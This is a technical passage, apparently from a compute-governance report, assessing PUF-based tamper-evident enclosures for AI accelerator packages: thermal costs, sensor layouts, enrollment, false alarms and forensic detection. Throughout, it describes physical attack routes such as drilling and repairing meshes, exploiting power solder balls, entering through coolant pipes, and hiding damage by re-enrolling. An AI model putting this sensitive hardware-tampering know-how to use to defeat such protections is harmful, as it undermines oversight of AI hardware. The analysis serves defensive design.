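An accelerator package is smaller than the boards and servers that the researchers enclosed, and much larger than a smart-card chip. Heat is a harder problem than size, because the surface where an attacker would most easily reach the silicon must also stay in close contact with a cold plate.

### Two kilowatts from a palm-sized package

Nvidia's current data center GPU, Rubin, has two compute dies in one package, each about as large as lithography equipment can print. That is around 800 mm² per die, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), or about 1,600 mm² for the pair. The package also holds 288 GB of memory, which would be eight stacks at 36 GB each. The previous generation, Blackwell, had a similar layout. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*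 (2025) describes a GPU, taken from a commercial server, that has two nearly full-size dies and eight memory stacks.

According to AMD, its MI455X has twelve memory stacks, and the compute dies sit in separate bonded stacks. Google's TPU 8i has two core dies and another die that speeds up communication between cores (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

The companies say less about power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives 2.3 kW for each Rubin GPU, up from an earlier 1.8 kW. AMD has not disclosed the MI455X's power. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) estimates that it is above 2 kW, because a rack of them can draw 245 kW or more. The previous model drew up to 1.4 kW.

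| | Compute dies | Memory | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | Two, about 800 mm² each | 288 GB | 2.3 kW (press report) | Liquid, arriving at 45 °C |
| AMD MI455X | Stacked | 432 GB in 12 stacks | Above 2 kW (press estimate) | Liquid |
| Google TPU 8i | Two, plus one for communication | 288 GB | Not stated | Liquid |

None of these descriptions gives the package's outer dimensions. For comparison, Intel's largest Granite Rapids server processor measures 70 by 105 mm, according to *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026). Intel has also shown a test package 240 mm square, although the sample on display had warped severely. The estimates below assume a package 75 mm square, which is a reasonable guess for a current accelerator.

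### What a layer on the dies would cost

Most of the heat leaves through the backs of the dies, so it has to cross anything that lies between them and the cold plate. For a flat layer, the temperature difference from one side to the other is

ΔT = P × t ÷ (k × A)

where P is the power, t is the layer's thickness, k is its thermal conductivity and A is its area.

The Fraunhofer cover has nine layers. Four are plastic film or adhesive, with a total thickness of 129 micrometers. The other five are copper, which adds almost no thermal resistance. Plastics typically have a thermal conductivity of about 0.2 watts per meter-kelvin (W/mK). The conductivity of the Philips coating is harder to estimate because it depends on the mix of particles and on how densely the sprayed layer packs. The table assumes 1 W/mK for this coating, and all the temperatures are estimates.

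| Layer on 1,600 mm² of die | Thickness | Assumed conductivity | Difference at 1,200 W | Difference at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic in the Fraunhofer cover | 129 µm | 0.2 W/mK | 480 K | 930 K |
| Same thickness, with a heat-conducting filler | 129 µm | 1 W/mK | 97 K | 185 K |
| Only the film between the electrodes | 12 µm | 0.2 W/mK | 45 K | 86 K |
| Philips coating | 6 µm | 1 W/mK | 4.5 K | 8.6 K |

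If the dies can run at up to 100 °C and the coolant is at 45 °C, the temperature can drop by at most 55 K between the transistors and the water. The Fraunhofer cover could then carry at most about 136 W, even if the rest of the path had no thermal resistance. The table somewhat overstates the problem because its figures are based on all the heat passing through the compute dies. But if the memory produced a quarter of the heat, the temperature difference across the cover would still be about 700 K.

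Thinner plastic would not make the design work, because the electrodes need the 12-micrometer film between them to form capacitors, and that film alone would use up more than the whole 55 K. A mesh on the dies would need a different insulator, probably a mineral one. The optical sheet from Lincoln Laboratory and the glitter-filled resin from Delft are both polymers, so they are ruled out for the same reason.

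Immler and colleagues partly address the heat problem by leaving room under their cover for a heat sink, which spreads the heat before it reaches the plastic. This is adequate for a cryptographic card, but even if a heat sink spread 2,300 W perfectly evenly over the full 140 mm square, the temperature drop across the plastic would still be about 76 K.

The mineral coating, by contrast, would use about a sixth of the 55 K. An operator could make up for it by supplying the coolant at about 36 °C instead of 45 °C, or by running the accelerator at roughly a seventh less power. Lower power would reduce performance, and cooler water might require a chiller. With water as warm as 45 °C, a data center often needs no chiller, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If the coating's real conductivity were 0.5 W/mK, it would use 17 K, nearly a third of the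 55 K.

Chip companies are trying to remove layers from this path. TSMC, which manufactures most leading AI chips, tested a package with four heated dies and eight memory stacks, cooled with water at 40 °C. At ordinary flow rates, the package could dissipate 1.9 to 2.3 kW with a metal lid between the dies and the cold plate, and 2.5 to 3.0 kW without the lid. Ahmad and colleagues report that pumping more than four liters per minute hardly helped in either case, because the thermal interface material, the soft layer that fills the gap under the cold plate, had become the bottleneck. With the same 100 °C limit as before, a 6-micrometer mineral coating would cancel more than half of the gain from removing the lid.

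### Reading a coating through the back of a die

A coating that lets heat through still needs sensors next to it. The comb-shaped sensors that Tuyls and colleagues used are in the chip's top metal layer, which faces the substrate in an accelerator package. The transistors and perhaps half a millimeter of silicon would separate them from a coating on the chip's exposed back.

The electric field of a comb does not reach that far. Its strength falls with distance z roughly as

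e^(−2πz/λ)

where λ is the distance from one tooth to the next tooth of the same polarity. With λ at 10 micrometers, nothing measurable would be left after 500 micrometers. With λ at 1 mm, about 4% of the field would remain. A particle's effect on the capacitance depends on the square of the field, so it would be only about 0.2% as large as at the comb's surface. Each sensor would also have to be several millimeters wide to hold a few teeth, which leaves room for only about 100 sensors on 1,600 mm² of silicon. Sensors this large would hardly notice a small hole.

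Silicon's conductivity makes the problem worse. In a wafer with a typical resistivity of 10 ohm-centimeters, charges rearrange quickly enough to screen out electric fields that oscillate below about 15 gigahertz. Ordinary capacitance measurements use much lower frequencies, so they would not detect the coating.

Higher-frequency signals do pass through silicon. At 263 gigahertz, the frequency the MIT tag uses, silicon behaves mostly as an insulator, so the tag could read the particles in the glue behind it. Of the prototypes, this one comes closest to what an accelerator needs. But on an accelerator, the layer in that position has to pass two kilowatts of heat into a cold plate, which the tag's glue did not have to do. Thermal interface materials often contain metal or ceramic particles already, so one of them might serve as the fingerprint, but this would have to be tested separately.

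The other possibility is to put the sensors on the back of the die. Chipmakers already run vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, in memory dies and the bridges that connect dies, and TSMC has shown that it can form tiny cooling pillars on the backs of finished dies. A manufacturer could build combs there, connect them to the front through vias, and spray the coating over them. It could also bond a thin sensor die on top of the compute die. Silicon conducts heat well, so a sensor die 100 micrometers thick would add only about 1.5 K at 2,300 W, not counting the bond and the coating. Both options require the chip company to redesign the product, and neither could be retrofitted.

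Covering the whole package would also be difficult. After allowing for what a damaged reading reveals, the Philips design needs about 126 sensors for a strong key. Spread over 1,600 mm², these would be about 3.6 mm apart, leaving plenty of room to drill between them. For every 0.3 mm hole to at least touch a sensor, the gaps would have to be narrower than about 0.2 mm, which would require nearly 15,000 sensors of the size Philips used.

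### More cells from a smaller mesh

A mesh does not have this problem, because its tracks cover the whole surface, but it has to supply enough independent PUF cells from a smaller area. The tracks in the Fraunhofer cover repeat every 200 micrometers. A 75 mm square with the same spacing would have about 140,000 crossings (375 × 375), compared with about 460,000 in the cover.

The smaller mesh would also need more than the cover's 128 cells: at least 459 by Maringer and Hiller's estimate, and about 1,400 to be sure. Dividing fewer crossings among more cells leaves each cell with less random variation. Immler and colleagues model each crossing as an independent random capacitor. The spread of a sum of such capacitors grows with the square root of their number, so the spread of a cell with n crossings in each of its two nodes should be about

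30 fF × √(n ÷ 1,800)

The next table applies this to the smaller mesh and compares the result with the noise of a single reading, 1.7 femtofarads. The bits per cell come from the formula and interval widths that the Fraunhofer group used for its cover.

| PUF cells | Crossings per node | Estimated spread | Spread ÷ noise | Bits per cell, single reading | Bits per cell, ten readings averaged | Bits per cell, with allowance for temperature |
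|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 549 | 16.6 fF | 9.7 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 459 | 153 | 8.8 fF | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,400 | 50 | 5.0 fF | 2.9 | about 1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

As the number of cells increases, each holds fewer bits, but the total still rises. With the allowance for temperature, the total is about 430 bits for 128 cells, 1,100 for 459 and 2,300 for 1,400.

Single readings would be too noisy for the finer divisions. With 459 cells, the smaller spread would limit even a perfect code to protecting about 104 bits instead of 128. Averaging ten readings cuts the noise to about 0.5 femtofarads, which raises the ratio of spread to noise to 17. Maringer and Hiller assumed the same ratio, so their minimum applies almost unchanged to the smaller mesh. With 1,400 cells, four intervals per cell are enough. A value in the middle of the narrowest interval then has room for 3.3 standard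 deviations of averaged noise on either side, so about 99.9% of averaged readings stay inside the interval, whereas nearly a third of single readings would fall outside it.

Measuring more cells takes longer. At 0.3 ms per cell, ten readings take 1.4 seconds for 459 cells and 4.2 seconds for 1,400. Immler and colleagues estimate that measuring all the receiving electrodes at once would be about eight times as fast for their cover, and the same change would help here.

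The noise might also be lower than the table assumes. It comes partly from the large capacitance between each electrode and the shields, which would be much lower in a smaller, more finely divided mesh. A larger package would also help a little, since one of 70 by 105 mm would have about 30% more crossings and therefore 14% more spread.

Finer tracks would be only a partial remedy. Tracks 25 micrometers wide would give 16 times as many crossings, each with a sixteenth of the area. If etching leaves the edges equally rough at any width, the spread of a cell stays about the same. Finer tracks would still catch smaller holes.

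The more awkward limit comes from the layout. The minimum of 459 cells assumes that a hole damages 18% of them, as in the Fraunhofer cover. But adding cells requires more electrodes, so each one crosses a smaller share of the cells. A layout with 30 driven and 31 receiving electrodes has 465 cells, and a hole that cuts one electrode of each kind damages 45 of them, just under 10% of the total. For 10% damage, Maringer and Hiller raise their minimum to 850 cells.

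That figure includes a wide margin for lucky attacks, which is hardly necessary for a real hole. Counting only the bits the attacker is missing gives a more favorable result. In the 465-cell version, a hole damages 45 cells with three bits each, for a total of 135 bits, just above the target. With 54 driven and 52 receiving electrodes, there are 1,404 cells, and a hole damages 78 of them, which at two bits each makes 156 bits. A package-sized mesh could probably supply a strong key against holes that the attacker doesn't repair. But the 465-cell version would have almost no margin for repairs, and the Fraunhofer group's repairs restored most of the damaged cells.

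### Radio waves in a gap of one millimeter

Radio works poorly at the scale of a package. Staat and colleagues used wavelengths between about 3 and 14 cm in cases at least 9 cm high. They note that the 2.5 mm holes in their lids had a negligible effect on the radio waves because the holes were much smaller than the wavelength. In a package, a hole of that size would be a large breach, more than eight times as wide as the holes the Fraunhofer mesh is meant to detect.

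The method's sensitivity also depends on a large number of echoes. A metal cavity the size of the group's server supports about 7,000 standing waves below 9 gigahertz, while an empty, flat metal cavity 75 mm square and 1 mm high supports only 13. The fingerprint would have very little detail, and the needle would be detectable at few frequencies. Dies, memory and filler also take up most of the space under a lid.

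Shrinking the 9 cm server case to a gap of 1 mm would require wavelengths 90 times shorter, or frequencies from roughly 200 to 800 gigahertz. The group hoped to use radio chips that operate above 20 gigahertz, but their wavelengths are still up to 15 mm. At several hundred gigahertz, the design would resemble the MIT tag more than a radio alarm.

The tray that holds the accelerators is a better size for a radio system. Nvidia's new compute tray has no fans or internal cables, according to ServeTheHome, and fans were one of the main disturbances in the server trial. AMD puts four MI455X accelerators in a tray, so one radio system could monitor all four. It would still need a battery, and it couldn't monitor the inside of the packages. An attacker who got into the tray without changing the radio signal would meet no further obstacle.

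### Three places for the barrier

Since no single material suits every side of the package, the choice of layout largely decides what remains exposed.

| Layout | Still exposed | Location of the evaluation circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Coating on the backs of the dies | Memory stacks, substrate, solder balls | Inside the compute dies |
| Mesh around the rim and underside | Backs of the dies, openings for the solder balls | Small chip on the substrate |
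| Enclosure that includes the cold plate | Coolant pipes, power and network connections | Circuit board inside the enclosure |

A coating on the backs of the dies protects the best place for a state laboratory to attack, because someone who wants to edit a die's circuits or read its registers would normally grind down the silicon and work from the back. If the evaluation circuit is in the same die, the readings never travel over an external wire.

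However, everything beside the compute dies remains exposed. Memory stacks come from other companies, and the top die of a stack is ordinary memory without sensors. The wires between memory and compute are somewhat better protected because they are so small. Ahmad and colleagues describe an example design from Marvell with lines 2 micrometers wide and 2-micrometer gaps, and a standard stack of the newest memory has 2,048 data lines. Tapping enough of them to follow the data would be very hard, but an attacker might need only a few to interfere with a calculation. Petrie and Aarne consider a chip-level enclosure and expect that it may still need a larger one around it to keep tools away from the surface.

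By contrast, a mesh around the rim and underside stays out of the main path of the heat and covers the substrate's wiring. The manufacturer could build it into the substrate instead of adding a flexible cover, which would also allow much finer tracks. The measurement chip that Garb and colleagues describe is about 5 mm square, so it would take up less than half a percent of the substrate's area. Connecting the chip would be harder, because both ends of every electrode have to reach it. That requires 122 connections for the 465-cell mesh and 212 for the larger one, compared with 64 for the Fraunhofer cover.

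This layout is weak on the underside, because each of the several thousand solder balls needs a conductor that passes through the mesh. If the balls are 1 mm apart, the mesh has an opening every millimeter. Copper fills each opening, but an attacker can drill out the copper.

Losing a signal connection would usually stop the accelerator, but losing a power connection would not. At 0.8 volts, 2,300 watts requires nearly 2,900 amperes. If 2,000 balls bring in this current, each carries about 1.4 amperes, and drilling out five of them would increase the load on the others by only a quarter of a percent. The attacker would then have five ready-made passages through the mesh, in the same places on every unit of the model.

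The 2024 design that derives its key from the capacitances of solder bumps and board traces could help because it works on the side that the mesh has to leave open. But it would also have to measure power connections to detect the loss of five power balls, and these connections lie in parallel on large copper planes, so losing one would barely change the measurement.

Even a perfect barrier underneath would leave the top unprotected. The cold plate comes off with a few screws, and under it are the bare backs of the dies or a lid that anyone can remove. The mesh might detect bending of the package or a disturbance at the rim, but not a hole in the middle of a die.

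The third layout puts the mesh on the outside of the cold plate, where the water carries the heat away. Plastic is not a problem in this layout because almost no heat has to cross it. Two Fraunhofer-style covers, one over the cold plate and one under the board, would enclose the package and its voltage converters. An upper cover 75 mm square with sides 20 mm high would have about 290,000 crossings, twice as many as in the table above. The board would have more than enough room for the evaluation circuit, and the 0.6 watts that the Fraunhofer version draws would be negligible compared with the accelerator's 2,300 watts.

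This layout also replaces the thousands of solder balls at the boundary with far fewer wires. Accelerator modules commonly take their power at around 50 volts, so a few thick conductors can carry the current, which is about 46 amperes instead of 2,900. The links to other accelerators need more wires. Nvidia lists the total bandwidth of Rubin's main link as 3,600 gigabytes per second, which would take about 144 pairs of wires at 200 gigabits per second per pair. The device can encrypt the data on these wires, and the designer can route them out sideways through a seam, like the cables in enclosures for cryptographic cards.

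Water is harder to route through a seam. A pipe needs a bore of about 5 mm to carry two liters per minute at a moderate speed, and two pipes are needed. Each bore is about 17 times as wide as the hole that the mesh guards against. Nvidia designs its trays for easy removal from the rack, so anyone who disconnects a tray can reach into the open pipes.

The kind of cooling determines what an attacker can reach through the pipe. With an ordinary cold plate, the pipe ends in a metal chamber, and the base of the chamber separates the attacker's tool from the dies. The designer can make the pipe bend sharply and wrap a mesh sleeve around it, which should stop a straight drill. A flexible tool or an acid that dissolves copper could follow the bends. A flow or pressure sensor might detect either, but only with the power on.

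Newer cooling methods remove the metal base. TSMC's pillars bring the water into direct contact with the silicon, and its test package dissipated 4 kW at four liters per minute and 5.3 kW at eight. Microsoft etched channels into the silicon of a working Nvidia GH200, which roughly halved the package's thermal resistance. Ahmad and colleagues report no measurable erosion of the channels after six months. In these designs the coolant pipe leads straight to the back of the die. A particle coating on the channel walls would be in the right place to detect an intruder, but it would have to survive years of flowing water. Water also has a much higher dielectric constant than the coating, so a capacitance sensor close to it would respond strongly to bubbles.

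Sealing in the cold plate would also prevent technicians from renewing the thermal interface material or cleaning the plate by hand. In six months of tests, Microsoft recorded nine possible clogging events among about 4,370 observations, and the rate fell over time. Flushing the channels from outside might clear most such clogs. A leak inside the enclosure would probably mean scrapping the accelerator.

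The enclosure around the cold plate nevertheless looks like the most practical of the three. It is closest to a design that researchers have built and tested by drilling, it needs no changes to the dies, and its largest openings are for two pipes rather than thousands of solder balls. But it would have to work at higher temperatures than the prototypes did. At two liters per minute, water that enters at 45 °C leaves at about 62 °C, slightly above the warmest conditions in the Fraunhofer temperature tests and far above the 35 °C limit of the wiretap code by Garb and colleagues.

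## Enrollment and re-measurement from factory to retirement

An accelerator passes through several companies before it enters service and may then run for five years or more. A fingerprint can reveal only changes between an enrollment and a later re-measurement, so the timing of the enrollment determines which part of the accelerator's life the enclosure protects. *FORTRESS* includes a life-cycle plan for a security module, but nobody has taken a PUF enclosure through the life of an accelerator, so the entries in this table are expectations.

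| Stage | What may change the fingerprint | Who measures it | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Fresh material settles | Package manufacturer | Manufacturing defect |
| Burn-in | Heat | Package manufacturer | Material not yet stable |
| Soldering to the board | Oven heat, new electrical connections | Board manufacturer | Heat shift or swapped package |
| Shipping | Cold, moisture, vibration | Nobody, if the power is off | – |
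| Installation | Clamping pressure, different coolant temperature | Device, with owner and inspector present | Rough transport or tampering on the way |
| Daily operation | Temperature, aging | Device, at every start | Noise, wear or intrusion |
| Repair | Opening the enclosure | Authorized workshop | Nothing, since opening it destroys the old fingerprint |
| Resale | Transport | Device, with buyer and inspector present | Wear or tampering by the seller |
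| Retirement | Years of accumulated wear | Inspector | Wear or undiscovered intrusion |

### Before or after the soldering oven

Burn-in, which runs new chips hot so that weak ones fail in the factory, could also stabilize the fingerprint before enrollment, as temperature cycling did for the Delft glitter resin. Tuyls and colleagues specify a fixed enrollment temperature because their chip corrects every later reading relative to that temperature.

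Soldering is a greater risk. Lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, and the ovens that attach packages to boards get hotter than that. The Fraunhofer group never heated its covers above 110 °C. A coating on the dies or a mesh in the substrate would have to go through the oven, and nobody has measured how much of the fingerprint would survive. Connecting the package to the board's wiring could also change the capacitances, even if the heat did not. If the manufacturer enrolls the package before soldering, the key may be lost before the accelerator is finished.

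Enrolling the package afterwards leaves an interval in which its fingerprint protects nothing. Someone could alter or replace the package on its way to the board factory, or divert it so that it never gets a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne worry about such diversion and expect retrofitted parts to need extra supply-chain security. Inspectors could at least check that the number of packages made equals the number enrolled plus the number scrapped.

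The manufacturer could also measure the fingerprint both before and after soldering. Suppose the oven shifts each cell of a mesh at random, with a standard deviation of 10 femtofarads. That is more than an interval of the Fraunhofer cover, so the old key would be lost. But the cells differ from one another by about 30 femtofarads, so the correlation between the two sets of readings would still be

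30 ÷ √(30² + 10²) = 0.95

Two unrelated meshes with 128 cells would rarely reach a correlation of 0.3. The comparison would prove that this is the same package, but it would not rule out tampering. The Fraunhofer group's repaired 0.3 mm hole altered only eight cells, which would barely affect the correlation.

An enclosure around the cold plate does not go through the soldering oven because the manufacturer fits it to a finished board. However, this leaves the accelerator unprotected for longer, including during soldering and board tests. Packaging, soldering and enclosing the accelerator at one guarded site would help.

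### A second enrollment after transport

Makers of conventional security modules rely partly on procedures to protect them during shipping. Fortanix, for example, attaches tamper-evident labels to its appliance at the factory, ships it directly to the customer with trusted couriers, and provides instructions for inspecting it on arrival. With a PUF enclosure, the customer can also start the device and check whether it recovers its factory key.

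Transport may shift the fingerprint slightly, which leaves less tolerance for later aging. Garb and colleagues therefore chose a scheme that allows a second enrollment. In some other schemes the key comes from the fingerprint itself, so enrolling the same object again gives much the same secret. In theirs, the key is a random number that the helper data tie to the fingerprint, and the device can replace it. A safe procedure might have these steps:

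1. The device recovers the old key and decrypts its other keys with it.
2. It averages many new readings of the fingerprint and picks a new random key.
3. It computes new helper data and encrypts its other keys again under the new key.
4. It restarts to check that it can recover the new key.
5. It deletes the old helper data and the old encrypted copy.

If anything goes wrong before the last step, the device can still return to its old key.

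Replacing the key does not help if an attacker already has the old one. In the earlier example with three cells, the fingerprint was 001110, the key 10 became the codeword 111000, and the device stored 110110. An attacker who knows the old key and the old helper data can combine 111000 with 110110 to get the fingerprint, 001110. If the device then chooses the new key 01, whose codeword is 000111, it stores 001001. The attacker can combine 001001 with the fingerprint to get 000111, and so recover the new key.

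A hash function would make this harder. *PUF for the Commons* (2023), which describes key generation for small networked devices, hashes the error-correction output and uses only the hash as the key. An attacker cannot work back from a stolen hash to the codeword, but can still recover it by capturing the output before it is hashed. Garb and colleagues consider it an advantage that their scheme needs no hash function, but a device that may enroll more than once should probably have one.

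### How a new enrollment can hide an attack

If someone drills into an accelerator during shipping and the customer then enrolls it without checking the old key, the new helper data will fit the damaged enclosure. The device will recover its key at every start and appear intact. In the governance schemes, the owner may be the attacker, and would then have a strong reason to request a new enrollment.

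The simplest safeguard is to refuse a new enrollment unless the device first recovers its old key. This catches a large change but can miss a series of small ones. Suppose the error correction tolerates five wrong cells, and an attacker can drill and repair a hole so well that only four cells change. The old key still works, and the new enrollment resets the count to zero. After three rounds, twelve cells differ from the factory state, and the device has never reported an error. The limit on drift should therefore apply to the total change since the first enrollment. To check it, the device or the inspector has to keep some record of the original fingerprint.

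Someone also has to authorize the change. In the Philips design, the chip accepts only helper data signed by the enroller, so an owner cannot enroll it alone. *PUF for the Commons* adds that an unauthorized enrollment could invalidate helper data that still work, which is another reason to authenticate the request. In one version of the Philips design, the chip outputs its key once so that the enroller can sign a value computed from it. The enroller then destroys the output circuit, which prevents any second enrollment, fraudulent or legitimate.

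If enrollments relied on a single signing key, anyone who stole it could approve any altered chip. Petrie and Aarne want changes to an accelerator's rules to require approval from several parties named in advance, and the same requirement would suit enrollments. The manufacturer, the owner and an inspector could each sign a record with the date, the temperature, the number of corrected cells and a reference to the previous record. The device would also need a counter that nobody can turn back, or an attacker could restore an old set of helper data along with the keys it protected.

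If the device can't recover its old key after transport, none of these signatures can show that it is intact. According to *Tamper Protection*, a page in Thales' documentation for its Luna security modules, a module locks after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the module. An accelerator could lock the same way, but clearing the event would not restore the PUF key, so the accelerator would have to return to a trusted site for a physical examination and new keys.

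### What the aging tests cover

Little evidence exists on how the fingerprints age. The best data come from the damp-heat test of the Fraunhofer covers, and most cells recovered afterward. Immler and colleagues do not say how many hours the test lasted, so the result can't be converted into years of service.

Because the covers were dried again after the damp phase, the result shows only that moisture did no lasting damage to most cells. A damp cover might still give the wrong key, since plastic films absorb water, which raises their capacitance. An accelerator that has been in a humid warehouse might fail its first check and pass after a few warm hours, so it should dry out before anyone treats a mismatch as tampering.

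The amount of drift that a design allows for affects how much damage it can miss. Immler and colleagues set the width of their intervals with the formula

width = 2 × 3.29 × σ + 2 × d

where σ is the noise after averaging ten readings, about 39 points on their measuring scale, and d is the largest expected drift. The factor 3.29 keeps 99.9% of noisy readings inside the interval. The next table applies the formula to several amounts of drift. Because the device shifts each enrolled value to the middle of its interval, a change of up to half the width can go unnoticed.

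| Drift allowed for | Source of the figure | Interval width | Change that can go unnoticed | Bits per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points (0.4 fF) | Most cells after the damp-heat test | 317 points | 2.1 fF | 4.9 |
| 130 points (1.7 fF) | Fraunhofer temperature test, corrected | 517 points | 3.5 fF | 4.2 |
| 400 points (5.4 fF) | Higher value that Immler and colleagues consider | 1,057 points | 7.1 fF | 3.1 |
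| 1,500 points (20 fF) | Worst cell at 60 °C in the analysis by Garb and colleagues | 3,257 points | 22 fF | 1.5 |

The cover would remain usable with 400 points of drift. At 1,500 points, each cell would hold little information and could change by more than two-thirds of the normal spread between cells without affecting the key. Good temperature correction therefore makes the enclosure both more reliable and better at detecting damage.

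### Measuring before the accelerator warms up

The Fraunhofer tests ran from −20 to +60 °C, a range that Garb and colleagues point out is too narrow even for some security modules. HP's Atalla Ax160 reports tampering only below −20 °C or above 100 °C, so its cover would have to work at all temperatures in between. An accelerator would also need a wider range than the one tested, because a mesh around the cold plate would be close to water that leaves at about 62 °C, and a coating on the dies might approach 100 °C. An aircraft hold at −40 °C is below the tested range, but the device would be off during the flight and would only have to recover afterwards.

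The device can recover the key within a much narrower temperature range, because it needs the key at start-up, before the dies have heated up. With coolant flowing at 45 °C, a package that has been off for a few minutes should be close to 45 °C. If the manufacturer enrolls the package at that temperature, later readings need little correction.

In data from Garb and colleagues, most cells moved by up to 700 points between 20 and 60 °C and the worst by 1,500, or roughly 18 and 38 points per degree if the change is steady. If the device starts within 5 degrees of its enrollment temperature, most cells would move by less than 90 points and the worst by about 190. A 500-point interval leaves 250 points on either side, so even the worst cell would usually keep its value. With coolant at 30 °C, the worst cell would move by more than 500 points. A small heater could solve this by warming the enclosure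 to the same temperature, perhaps 50 °C, before every measurement.

Controlling the temperature also reduces one of the attacker's advantages. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the enrollment temperature, where heat causes no errors and the error correction can repair more of the damage from drilling. If every measurement takes place at that temperature, the designer can include less error correction for heat, which leaves much less to repair drilling damage.

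During operation, the alarm still has to adjust for changes in the mesh as it warms up. Immler and colleagues found that cells with larger differential capacitances drift more. This roughly fits the assumption Tuyls and colleagues made for their coating, that heat multiplies every cell's value by the same factor. The circuit could estimate that factor from all the cells together and divide it out. A hole would not fit the pattern, because it changes some cells much more than others. Whether the relationship holds above 60 °C is unknown.

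### False alarms in a fleet of 100,000

Designers usually want a PUF to recover the right key with a failure rate below one in a million, or even one in a billion, so that it hardly affects the reliability of the whole device, as Maringer and Hiller explain. The difference matters in a large fleet. If 100,000 accelerators each start once a day for five years, they recover their keys

100,000 × 365 × 5 = 182.5 million times

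At one failure in a million, the operator would see about 180 false alarms. At one in a billion, the expected number is about 0.2, so the fleet would probably have none.

The damage from a false alarm depends on how the device responds. The Philips chip shuts down permanently the first time its key fails the check. With a failure rate of one in a million, that rule would destroy about 180 healthy accelerators. If the device may retry once and the two attempts fail independently, both fail only once in a trillion starts, and the expected loss over five years is 0.0002 accelerators. Two or three attempts seem enough, and each further attempt could let an attacker with a probe inside the enclosure capture a new reading.

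Repeating the measurement does not help if a device's fingerprint has drifted too far. If one accelerator in a thousand aged this badly within five years, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100, however small the error rate from noise. An owner could also pass off altered devices as worn ones, since another 20 would hardly stand out if inspectors already expected about 100 worn devices.

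A laboratory can verify the noise figure, but it needs about three billion recoveries without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. At 384 ms for each set of ten readings, this would take more than 36 years with one Fraunhofer cover, but could take two weeks with a thousand. Adding covers does not shorten the test for aging, which requires either years or a well-understood accelerated test.

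### Telling wear from intrusion

A failed key recovery shows only that something has changed. An inspector with the original analog readings can see which cells changed and by how much. The following table shows part of a mesh after drilling, with invented changes measured in points. The hole has cut one driven electrode in pair 3 and receiving electrode 2.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
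|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving electrode 1 | +60 | −40 | +3,100 | +20 |
| Receiving electrode 2 | −1,200 | +900 | +4,000 | −1,100 |
| Receiving electrode 3 | +30 | −70 | +2,800 | +50 |
| Receiving electrode 4 | −20 | +80 | +3,300 | −60 |

The damage forms a cross, while ordinary wear would cause small changes throughout the mesh or larger ones in places under mechanical stress, such as the loose flaps of the Fraunhofer covers.

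The pattern of errors can also expose a repaired hole. After the Fraunhofer group reconnected the electrodes around its 0.3 mm hole, the remaining errors apparently all lay along the one damaged receiving electrode, which serves eight cells. Error correction might have to handle almost as many wrong cells on a hot day. But if eight of the 128 cells went wrong at random, the chance that they would all share one receiving electrode is about one in 90 billion.

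This does not prove an attack, because a cracked solder joint on that electrode could look the same. The inspector could X-ray for a hole but needs to know where to look. When Immler and colleagues drilled two holes that cut the same receiving electrode at different points, the full capacitances changed differently, and the group concludes that such readings can give a hole's rough position.

Optical fingerprints offer similar clues. In a 2024 thesis on the Delft resin, Moeskops found that temperature mainly affected the red channel of the image, whereas drilling changed red, green and blue together in one region.

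Keeping the original readings is dangerous, however, because anyone who combines them with the helper data can calculate the key. An inspector's database for 100,000 accelerators could be used to impersonate all of them. To protect the readings, each device could encrypt them at enrollment with an inspector's public key. The matching private key could stay offline, perhaps split among several parties. Encrypting each accelerator's readings under its own PUF key would be useless, because the inspector needs the readings when key recovery fails, and nobody could decrypt them then.

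It would be safer for the inspector to round the full capacitances to the nearest half picofarad before storing them. The alarm based on these capacitances reacts to changes of about 15%, or 7.5 picofarads for a typical node, which are still visible after rounding. The rounded values reveal almost nothing about the differences of 30 femtofarads that make up the key. Averaging 100 unrounded readings would cut the noise to about 3 femtofarads and expose much of the key.

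Two sets of helper data also record drift. In the earlier example, a cell enrolled at 1,130 points had a stored shift of +120. If the cell measures 1,230 at a second enrollment, the new shift is +20. The difference between the shifts, 100 points, is how far the cell has moved, and the inspector can calculate it without knowing either measured value.

The method shows only what remains of a change after whole intervals are subtracted. With intervals of 500 points, a change of 3,700 points would appear as 200. Comparing many cells would still distinguish wear from drilling, since wear gives differences close to zero and drilling gives differences scattered over the whole interval. Both enrollments should take place at the same temperature. Otherwise, cells with large values would drift more than the others, and the helper data would reveal which cells those are.

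### Repair, resale and retirement

Immler and colleagues did not design their unit for servicing, even by its legitimate owner. If a part under the cover fails, a workshop has to destroy the cover, replace the part, fit a new cover and enroll it. Petrie and Aarne write that a protected system can be kept reliable either by allowing regular maintenance or by letting the cluster tolerate some failed hardware. For accelerators in individual enclosures, tolerating failures is simpler, because the operator can switch off a faulty unit and send it back later.

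Repairs could outnumber false alarms. At the rate of hardware interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, 100,000 accelerators would have roughly 15,000 interruptions a year. If only 5% of these required opening the enclosure, a workshop would have to fit and enroll about 750 new covers a year, compared with 37 false alarms from noise at a rate of one in a million. Each repair is also a chance to get an altered chip approved, because no old fingerprint is left to check. The workshop therefore needs the same supervision as the factory, and it should examine the board and dies before closing the new cover.

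At resale, the buyer wants to know that the seller has not opened the accelerator. The device can prove that it recovers the same key as before by signing a random number, and the signed records show how often someone has enrolled it and who was present. A new enrollment shortly before the sale, with no inspector's signature, would be a reason to refuse the device. Erasing the seller's data keys does not change the device's identity, so the inspectors' records stay valid under the new owner.

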